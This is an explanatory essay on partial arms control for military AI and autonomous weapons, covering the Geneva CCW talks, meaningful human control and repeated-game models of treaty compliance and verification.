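# Partial governance of military AI: bilateral agreements, imperfectly enforced treaties and accountability for weapon systems

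## What lies between a global ban and no rules at all

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons. Since 2014 governments have argued about whether weapons that pick their own targets need new international rules. They do so mostly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 128 parties in 2026. The parties add rules on specific weapons by protocol and decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Campaign groups want a treaty that outlaws autonomous weapons everywhere, while Russia and the United States, among others, reply that the law of war already covers them. Arms control includes any agreement between states to limit the development, possession, transfer or use of weapons. It has mostly produced results between these two positions, such as a treaty that some powers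 refuse to join or a promise without legal force.

### The systems in question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI. Designers can also get autonomy from predefined sequences of tasks, as the Finnish Institute of International Affairs points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026).

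On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times report relayed in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module (a small computer that can run AI models) and still-readable object-recognition code inside the wreck. This account comes from Russia's opponent in the war. A drone would also carry recognition software if a person picked the target and the software only kept the drone pointed at it, so these components alone do not prove that AI chose the target. As late as November,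 NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still remotely in control.

AI decision support is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. According to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, it combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and the Pentagon made it a formal "program of record" in March 2026. The United States and Israel used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about one target every minute and a half. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a given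 strike, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. But it does show why critics doubt that the person who formally decides always considers the decision carefully.

AI in nuclear command means software in the systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no strike to examine. The fear is that a model will mistake harmless data for a launch, and that leaders with minutes to decide will believe the false alarm. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

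The Geneva talks deal with autonomous weapons, not decision support, but the two are hard to separate. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that holds the talks and is open to all parties, agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function.

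In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that a component in a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could feed one. States might then have to conduct a weapon review of it, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check that their forces can use a new weapon lawfully. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this. The same targeting software could change from decision support to part of an autonomous weapon if someone removes the step at which a person presses "approve".

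### Meaningful human control

Many proposals for regulation rely on meaningful human control, the standard that a human must understand a particular use of force and be able to limit or stop it. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson describes the idea as increasingly central but its operational definition as "politically contested". The disagreement is mostly over detail, since even Russia says that humans must keep control.

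The fullest attempt to define human control is in the Geneva drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of that December, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. Those responsible should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the operation, and its operators should be able to deactivate it in time. For example, a commander might send a drone against radars only, within five square kilometres, for half an hour, with at most two attacks and a working abort signal. On this reading, the commander may control the drone by setting these limits, without approving either attack.

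States that accept similar wording still disagree about what it requires. Hours before the group adopted its final text, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants to keep the specific measures and add more.

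### The case for a ban and the case for existing law

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called in 2012 for a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban doubt that a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter as well as a soldier can, or judge when civilian harm would be excessive. They also warn of an accountability gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm. They want to act early because militaries rarely give up a weapon they have come to rely on, and because, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or build. There is also a moral argument that a life-and-death decision should never rest with an algorithm, which ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds called "a moral red line". This argument gives the firmest ground for a ban without exceptions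 because it does not depend on how well the weapons perform, whereas better engineering might answer the worry about civilians.

Those who think existing law suffices start from international humanitarian law, which obliges fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. It applies to every weapon and puts duties on states and people rather than on machines, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon stays answerable for it. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for extra preventive restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also argues that current law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment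 in the Yale Law Journal, gives some reasons for this view: robots feel neither fear nor anger and may have better sensors than soldiers, and a robotic submarine far from any civilian would hardly ever break the law. But it concludes that general standards leave commanders to guess in the heat of battle what the law requires, and that states should write specific rules. Existing law also does not bind all states equally. Turkey pointed out in September that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and will conduct weapon reviews only according to its own obligations.

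### Five respects in which an arrangement can be partial

An arrangement can fall short of a universal, enforced ban in its membership, coverage, legal force, monitoring, or consequences for violations.

An agreement can include anywhere from two states to all of them. The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Thirty-five states endorsed the closing document of the February 2026 summit, compared with about sixty for each of the two before it. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that neither the United States nor China signed this time.

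A rule can cover a whole class of weapon or a single use of it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes partial limits of this kind. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to confine the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That would rule out targeting a bus, which may carry troops in the morning and civilians by the afternoon, when a weapon relying on the morning's information could still attack it. Some arrangements don't limit weapons. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and data exchanges, aim only to stop rivals from misreading each other.

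A treaty legally binds its parties, while a political commitment is a promise between states without legal force. Monitoring an agreement depends on verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping it. Weak verification matters most where a party could achieve breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a militarily useful violation. If a party breaches the agreement, the others may do nothing, complain, withdraw benefits or impose sanctions.

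| Respect | Range | A real arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who joins | Two states to all states | REAIM's 2026 document: 35 states, without the US or China |
| What it covers | One use of a weapon to a whole class | CCW Protocol IV: bans lasers designed to blind permanently, leaves other military lasers alone |
| Whether it binds in law | Political statement to treaty | The expert group's 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019): agreed by consensus, not binding |
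| How far anyone monitors it | No checks to on-site inspection | Anti-Personnel Mine Convention (1997): parties report on their own conduct |
| What follows a breach | Nothing to sanctions | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): members can suspend a violator's rights, and took away Syria's vote in 2021 |

An arrangement can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The anti-personnel mine convention is a binding ban on an entire class of weapon, but the United States, China, Russia and India never joined it. Stricter terms can mean fewer members, and governments disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

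### The "ban or bust" argument

In 2026 Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a "ban or bust" mentality had stalled the debate at the United Nations (UN). Diplomats were stuck on whether to negotiate a binding treaty, although their governments were weighing many other questions, such as how restrictive a rule should be, whether it should deal with human rights and international security as well as harm in war, and whether a treaty, a political commitment or continued talks would do most to change how states behave. Blanchard thinks the focus on a treaty leaves everyone with a narrow idea of success. He says states may have more in common than they realise, or the larger number of considerations may make a deal harder, and nobody can tell which until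 they talk more openly.

The essay draws on a SIPRI study by Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They held confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups and with non-governmental organisations, and read the official statements and documents alongside them. From these they drew eight factors that shape national positions:

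- the scope of an obligation
- its likely impact
- timing
- coherence with other talks
- whether to judge a result on its own or as one step in a series
- geopolitical and domestic pressures
- the legitimacy of the process
- who takes part

Countries tend to stress humanitarian risk when their foreign ministry leads on the issue, and military usefulness when their defence ministry does. Some interviewees thought the expert group would make no new rules until an autonomous weapon had caused a conspicuous humanitarian disaster, as Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had spurred the 2008 treaty on those weapons. Some expected a binding instrument to take another decade.

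Blanchard and Goussac report three findings. First, governments weigh these factors in private but rarely raise them in multilateral meetings, partly because speaking time is short and national policymaking is confidential, so the choice appears to be between a treaty and no treaty. Second, states agree on some points, above all their preference for the CCW as the forum, but a lack of political will and leadership holds them back. Third, states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general, where decision support raises overlapping problems.

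The study is good evidence that this range of views exists, but weaker evidence of how common each view is. It does not report the number of interviews, and confidentiality prevents readers from matching views to countries. It also cannot show that the nuances expressed in private would be reflected in a vote, since a government with a subtle position on eight factors may still have to answer yes or no on whether to open treaty negotiations.

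Some interviewees raised the main objection to partial measures. They fear that governments with low ambitions will accept a weak text and then claim to have done their duty, which would exhaust the existing will to regulate. One called a prohibition limited to "non-existent" weapons unacceptable. The statements of September 2026 give this fear some support. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria, which wants a treaty, said that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

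Incrementalists reply that even a declaration without legal force is better than nothing, because it can influence conduct in the meantime and give later negotiators agreed language to start from. Several interviewees said the Geneva talks had already changed national positions on developing and using these weapons, though Blanchard and Goussac only presume that military behaviour has followed. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* adds that codes of conduct often develop into treaties. It also concedes that the outright ban on landmines may have created a norm that strengthened the milder rules around it, which is some evidence for the other side. People disagreed in the same way about the compromise of November 2026, which gives states two years to propose rules that may or may not be binding. One campaigner called it a "nothing burger", while negotiators told NPR it was better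 than nothing.

Whether a weaker text makes a stronger treaty less likely depends on whose consent the treaty needs. Under consensus, a government that rejects a treaty can block it whether or not a weaker text exists, so the weaker text does little harm. Willing states can instead agree a treaty outside the UN, as they did with the landmine ban, without the consent of Russia or the United States. Such a treaty still needs its supporters' time and political effort, and long negotiations over a weaker text can use up both. Most of the people Blanchard and Goussac interviewed thought a treaty outside the UN unlikely or undesirable until every option inside it had run out.

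## How an agreement without an enforcer can hold

Courts can enforce a contract between two companies, but no authority can force a major military power to keep an agreement. An arms agreement between the United States and China would last only while each government preferred keeping it to losing it. Political scientists call such an agreement self-enforcing. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two rivals that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because shooting one down would invite the same in return. They would need no court for this, and perhaps no written treaty.

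### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study such restraint with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed not to deploy a certain weapon. In each round, say a year, each state decides in secret whether to comply or cheat. Its payoff depends on what both do:

| | The other state complies | The other state cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It complies** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
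| **It cheats** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

A state gets its highest payoff (T) when it cheats and the other complies. The next highest is R, when both comply, followed by P, when both cheat, and S, when it complies and the other cheats. In a single round, cheating gives each state a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would prefer R. Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats in one round may lose the agreement in later ones.

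How much that loss matters to a government depends on its discount factor d, the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives the next round relative to this one. At d = 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. The loss also depends on q, the chance that the other side catches a breach in the round when it happens. The simplest assumption is that once a breach is caught, the agreement collapses for good and both states get P in every later round.

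Now take a state that is thinking of cheating once. It gains T − R immediately. With probability q the other side catches it, and from the next round on it gets P instead of R. Adding up that difference over all later rounds, with each one discounted, gives a loss of d(R − P)/(1 − d). The state does better to comply if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

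Solving for q gives the condition for compliance:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

A state that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices faces the same threshold, because each round repeats the same gamble. S drops out of the formula because it falls on the victim. It still matters to a government deciding whether to sign, since a state that could be ruined by a single undetected breach will want much better monitoring than the formula requires.

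### Three cases

Set R = 3 and P = 1. The last column adds false alarms, which come up below.

| Case | Gain from one breach | Cost of losing the agreement | q needed | q needed with 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 5, d = 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| T = 15, d = 0.9 | 12 | 18 | 0.67 | above 1 (impossible) |
| T = 5, d = 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The first case is a weapon that gives a cheater only a small advantage. The other side needs to catch about one breach in nine, which ordinary intelligence work might manage. Lasers designed to blind permanently probably belong here. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) points out that armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they give up little by obeying the ban.

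T = 15 represents a weapon that could decide a war by surprise, perhaps a hidden swarm of autonomous drones able to destroy an enemy's air defences in one night. The other side now has to catch two breaches in three, which is hard if the breach is a software change inside a weapon that looks the same as before. If T is above 21, the gain is larger than 18 and even certain detection does not deter a breach, which is the simplest form of the breakout problem.

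The third case returns to the modest weapon, but the government cares much less about the future. This can be true of a government that isn't reckless, if the agreement may not last. Suppose it would normally have d = 0.9, but each year there is a one-in-three chance that the agreement will end for some unrelated reason, such as an election or a war. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Monitoring that is good enough for one pair of states could therefore be useless for another.

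Nobody can measure T for a drone swarm, so the numbers are only illustrations. They still show that inspection is one of several ways to make an agreement hold. For example, spreading air defences across more sites reduces what an attacker gains from a secret swarm, and so lowers the q the defender needs.

The historical record fits the model's emphasis on temptation. CNAS reviewed past attempts at arms control and judged that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to limit it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have found them too useful to give up. Chemical weapons also have some military value, since even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks and protective suits, but most states have refrained from using them. CNAS attributes this to the suffering they cause and the fear of retaliation in kind.

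### False alarms and additional parties

Monitors can also see a breach that never happened. Suppose that in each round when both states comply, there is a 5 percent chance that a faulty sensor or bad intelligence convinces one of them otherwise. If the agreement collapses for good after any alarm, it will last twenty rounds on average even if nobody ever cheats. An agreement with such a short life is worth less, so the threat of losing it deters less. With f as the chance of a false alarm and q as the chance of an alarm after a real breach, the condition becomes:

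q ≥ f + (1 − d + df)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The required q roughly doubles, to 0.21, for the modest weapon. It rises above 1 for the decisive weapon, so no monitoring system with that error rate could sustain the agreement.

States can protect themselves by using shorter punishments. If the other side catches every breach, suspending the agreement for two rounds is enough to deter cheating with the modest weapon at d = 0.9, but the decisive weapon requires eleven. States can therefore forgive sooner when the stakes are low, while a false alarm over a decisive weapon deprives them of a decade or more of cooperation. False alarms are a particular problem with autonomous weapons because an attack caused by jamming or a software fault may look just like a deliberate breach. The parties therefore have good reason to ask for an explanation before they retaliate.

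False accusations become more likely as an agreement gains members. Suppose each member has a 2.5 percent chance per round of being falsely accused, and any accusation ends the agreement for everyone. The chance of a false collapse is about 5 percent per round with two members, 7 percent with three and 22 percent with ten. The ten-member agreement would last between four and five rounds on average. Punishment also becomes harder to target. If one member cheats and the rest start building the weapon again, they threaten one another as well as the cheater. Each may also prefer to leave the expense of punishing to others.

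Compliance also becomes less attractive to the states that signed if a rival outside the agreement builds the weapon. If this lowers R from 3 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the q needed for the modest weapon rises from 0.11 to 0.33. CNAS concludes from past cases that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree, citing treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as examples.

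An agreement with more members has more states watching for breaches. If nine states each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a breach by the tenth, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 61 percent. That helps only if the states share their evidence and believe the evidence others share.

### Bargaining comes first

So far this section has treated the terms of the agreement as fixed. In practice states can choose from many possible agreements and disagree about which is best, so Fearon models cooperation in two phases. The states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. The bargaining is a war of attrition in which each side holds out for the one of two deals it prefers, and neither gets the benefits of an agreement until one gives way.

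A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a cheat has more to lose, but it also makes the agreement harder to reach. Each side has more reason to hold out for the better deal, since the terms will apply for longer, and another year of delay seems to matter less. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they settle within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the expected wait is one year. By the same formula, leaders who discounted the future by 5 percent a year would wait two years on average and settle within the first year only 39 percent of the time.

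Fearon applies this to the early Cold War, arguing that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, was holding out for better terms. Dulles wrote in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for too little in return. The memo suggests that the Soviet Union's refusal of on-site inspections in the 1950s, which meant nobody could have checked an agreement, was not the only obstacle. Matthew Evangelista, whose research on the period Fearon uses, concluded instead that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine. The memo supports Fearon's reading over Evangelista's, since Dulles wanted to use the American advantage in bargaining, but it is one official's view.

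A weakness of Fearon's theory is that it assumes only two deals are possible. In standard bargaining models, negotiators who can propose any compromise and know each other's limits agree at once. Long delays can return when each side hides its limits, but only in some versions of these models. Fearon also acknowledges that talks may drag on for simpler reasons, such as technical complexity or the time needed to build a coalition at home.

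Fearon's model also implies that governments will not bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. They may stay away, negotiate for publicity or sign something vague. The model is consistent with two explanations for the long Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Governments may be fighting over the terms because they expect to live with them for decades, or they may be in no hurry because they see no way to enforce a rule. Turkey's insistence in September that the agreed wording creates no new legal standard fits the first explanation better, because a government that thought the text would never matter would probably not have bothered to limit it.

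### Do good compliance records prove much?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, and that fear of punishment has little to do with it. They reasoned that foreign ministries would not put so much effort into drafting and negotiating treaties unless they expected them to constrain everyone who joined. When a state does fall short, they argued, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that the government could not control. They therefore recommended clearing up the dispute, offering help and making every state's conduct more visible. They saw sanctions as costly, and argued that because only major powers can impose them alone, other states doubt their legitimacy.

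Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They give the example of a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after the school board cuts rehearsals by 75 percent, because it has switched to easier music. Its performance doesn't show that rehearsals are a waste of money. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones that require little of them.

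Downs and colleagues call this missing factor the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the repeated game, a deeper treaty usually means a bigger difference between T and R. A treaty so shallow that T is 3.2 and R is 3 needs a q of only about 0.01 at d = 0.9, so nearly every state will comply without enforcement. Similarly, in their own model of tariff cuts, two periods of retaliation can support a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

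They find the same pattern in arms control. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, of 1972, froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any more. SALT II allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, by contrast, governments accepted stricter rules in the 1990s and also strengthened enforcement by making it much harder for a state that lost a case to block retaliation. Some treaty breaches were deliberate. Japan systematically exceeded the warship limits of the Washington Naval Treaty, which neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity can explain.

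Some deep agreements do not fit the claim that deep cooperation needs enforcement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty abolished a whole class of missile, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may be less deep than they look, because they are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That is a reasonable answer for START, signed in 1991, but it is less convincing for the missile treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to dissolve. Fearon also objects that if poor enforcement were keeping states from very valuable agreements, their leaders should be frustrated and looking for better ways to monitor each other, and American leaders in the 1950s mostly were not.

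Both camps want more transparency, but for different reasons. Chayes and Chayes thought that a high risk of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces what a cheater can expect to gain. Downs and colleagues think discovery matters only because of the reaction it provokes. Each view fits a different kind of weapon. A hidden drone swarm loses much of its value once the enemy knows about it and can prepare, so exposure alone lowers T. If a weapon works just as well in full view, its owner has no reason to worry about exposure unless someone responds.

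For military AI, the dispute means that a good compliance record is informative only if one knows what the armed forces would otherwise have built. States would comply almost perfectly with a ban on weapons that nobody has built, but that would reveal very little about how they would treat a ban on drones they already rely on.

### What belligerents have done in practice

War is a hard test for self-enforcement, because the parties are already doing each other as much harm as they can. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, studied whether states followed the laws of war in the twentieth century and explained compliance mainly by reciprocity, the expectation that the enemy will answer a violation with one of its own. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, gives a fuller account of the evidence.

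The dataset covers every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and Hyeran Jo, the main research assistant, split each war into pairs of enemies and recorded how each side treated the other on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical and biological weapons. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. They scored how serious and how frequent the violations were. Leaving out declarations of war, where an enemy cannot answer in kind, they had 947 cases with evidence to go on:

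| Level of compliance | What it means | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | Minor or infrequent violations | 32% |
| Low | Frequent major violations, but some regard for the rule | 21% |
| None | Major violations on a massive scale | 6% |

The two sides of a war tended to behave alike. In just over half of the cases they had the same level of compliance, and in more than 90 percent they were no more than one level apart. After one side's first violation, the other had an estimated chance of about five in six of committing one within five days. Morrow's figures do not show whether these were deliberate reprisals or how large they were. A brutal war can also make both armies behave badly, which may explain part of the similarity. When Morrow used statistical methods to separate out the effect of one side's conduct on the other's, reciprocity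 remained among the largest influences.

Ratification matters mainly through reciprocity. States complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, only slightly more than the 39 percent in other cases. But after Morrow controlled for the issue, the type of government and other factors, states responded more strongly to violations when both had ratified. Their response was roughly a quarter to two-fifths stronger than when neither had ratified, and more than twice as strong as when only the responding state had. Full compliance was also somewhat more likely when both had ratified. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, again concludes that joint ratification strengthens both compliance and reciprocity.

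Wars in which only one side had ratified had the worst overall record of compliance. This suggests that treaties may work poorly when rivals do not join together, but the evidence is limited to 106 pairings, and ratification is never random. States may ratify rules they already meant to follow, which would exaggerate a treaty's effect. Simmons, a scholar of treaty compliance, points out that comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers can also understate the effect, because states that never ratified may follow the treaty's norms anyway.

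Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this ranking to how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Such acts are like the false alarms in the model, because the enemy cannot easily tell whether a government ordered them. Autonomous weapons could fall at either end of this range. If only headquarters can release the targeting software, a breach would clearly be the state's act, as with gas. If a drone crew can switch off human approval in the field, the rule will probably be as hard to keep as the rules on prisoners.

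Morrow also looked for retaliation that spread from one issue to another, such as attacks on civilians in response to the abuse of prisoners, and found little sign of it. The test was weak, but its result is encouraging for partial agreements, because a rule on one kind of weapon may survive even if rules on others collapse.

### Unequal power, domestic politics and war

The condition for compliance has to hold for each state separately, and a stronger state often has less to lose if the agreement collapses. Suppose a weak state would then get P = 1, while its stronger rival would get 2.5 because it expects to do well in an arms race. With T = 5, R = 3 and d = 0.9, the rival needs to catch 11 percent of the weak state's breaches, but the weak state, which probably has the worse intelligence service, needs to catch 44 percent of its rival's.

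Fearon finds that the terms have to reflect this difference. The model uses the delay before detection instead of a chance of detection, and a state keeps the agreement if

r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z))

where r is the yearly discount rate, Δ is the delay in years, a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is the yearly cost of having no agreement and z is the state's share of the benefits. Take r = 0.1, a = 2 and c = 1. A state with half the benefits will comply even if the other side needs almost seven years to notice a breach, while one with a tenth of them will comply only if the delay is under about four and a half. If having no agreement costs that second state 3 a year instead of 1, it will put up with the poor deal and a delay of more than nine years. An agreement between unequal states is thus most stable when it favours the stronger one, which the weaker one may well find unjust.

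A state also needs the means to retaliate. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond in kind. Morrow identifies seventeen cases in which a state broke a rule unexpectedly early and on a large scale, and judges that in at least eleven of them the violator had the advantage even if the victim struck back. Across the whole dataset, however, relative power made little difference, and ratification by both sides largely removed the tendency of stronger states to commit more violations.

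Shifts in power cause a different problem. Tingley, a political scientist, studied a model in which one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength. The more the other side cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight now, so a high d, which sustains the agreement in the basic model, makes war more likely in this one. This could matter for military AI if one state believes its rival is about to gain a lasting lead.

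The model also treats each state as a single player, though governments change and officials disagree. An expected change of government lowers d, as in the third case above. Domestic politics can also weaken punishment. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who says it kept American officials from responding properly to Japanese naval violations that they knew of or suspected. But voters can also encourage compliance. Morrow found that democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more, while ratification alone made little difference to other governments. Democracies that had not ratified, however, had the worst record of all, partly because of their bombing campaigns. Chilton tested the role of voters with a survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* and found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

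War can shorten the future that the agreement depends on. A government that expects to fall within weeks has little reason to protect next year's restraint, and one about to win need not fear retaliation afterwards. But first violations mostly came early in a war, and the risk on any given day fell by more than half within the first month. Morrow found only nine cases in which a major violation of a rule first came after more than a year of war, and in five of them neither side was winning. This evidence supports neither Morrow's theory, which implied that late violations would come mostly from the side close to victory, nor the more common view that desperate losers commit them.

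A rule that survives the first weeks of a war therefore has a fair chance of lasting, though the risk of violation may fall partly because the least reliable states have already broken the rule. Rules on use have an advantage when the victim can see a violation and respond within days, because each round is then short and even a government that looks only a few months ahead has many rounds of mutual restraint to lose. Gas attacks on a battlefield meet that condition, but an attack by a drone that chose its own target may not, because the victims may be unable to tell whether a human approved the strike.

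## What can be verified about autonomy in a weapon

The same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack on its own, depending on its software. CNAS notes that other states may be able to see a weapon's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. Many remotely controlled weapons can already find, track and rank targets before waiting for a person to approve the attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that removing that wait could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks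 depending on the mission.

Reading the code would not settle whether a weapon is autonomous. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, acknowledges that even well-documented software is hard to interpret and that a state could obscure or encrypt it. Hardware can suggest that a weapon is autonomous but cannot rule it out. A weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably autonomous, but one with a link may still be able to attack without it.

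Missiles are easier to verify than autonomy. During the Cold War, satellites could count fixed silos, and inspectors could measure physical differences between missiles that looked alike. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Software is also easier to change after an inspection than a missile is, and an army could update a whole fleet of drones the same night.

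### How much monitoring a state can safely accept

A state could reassure its rival that it isn't secretly cheating on an arms control agreement by letting inspectors go everywhere, but states seldom do this. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat the inspected state in a war.

In their model, one state can try to arm while its rival monitors it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within a round with probability p. The rival detects an attempt with probability q, as in the repeated game above, and can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state can open itself to inspection or stay closed, which leaves the rival to rely on its own intelligence. Opening up raises q, but it may also raise W, the value the rival expects from war.

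Let V be what the first state gets without a deal, N what it gets once it has armed, and S the value that a deal saves by avoiding arms races and war. With d as the discount factor, the state will keep a deal that relies on intelligence alone if

d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dp(N − V) − k

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the rival catches the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become obvious. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. A deal with inspections must also meet a security requirement:

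1 + dW − k + d[pN + (1 − p)V] ≤ 1/(1 − d)

The right side is the total the two states have to share. The left side is the sum of what each could get by openly breaking the deal. The rival could go to war using what its inspectors had learned, and the other state could expel the inspectors and arm. If this sum is larger than the total, no division can satisfy both states.

For example, if d = 0.9, V = 2.5, N = 9, k = 0.05 and W = 6 before any inspections, the total to share is 10, and S is 10 − 6 − 2.5 = 1.5.

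| Chance that arming succeeds in a round | q needed without inspections | Highest W that a deal with inspections can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.33 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 6.3 |

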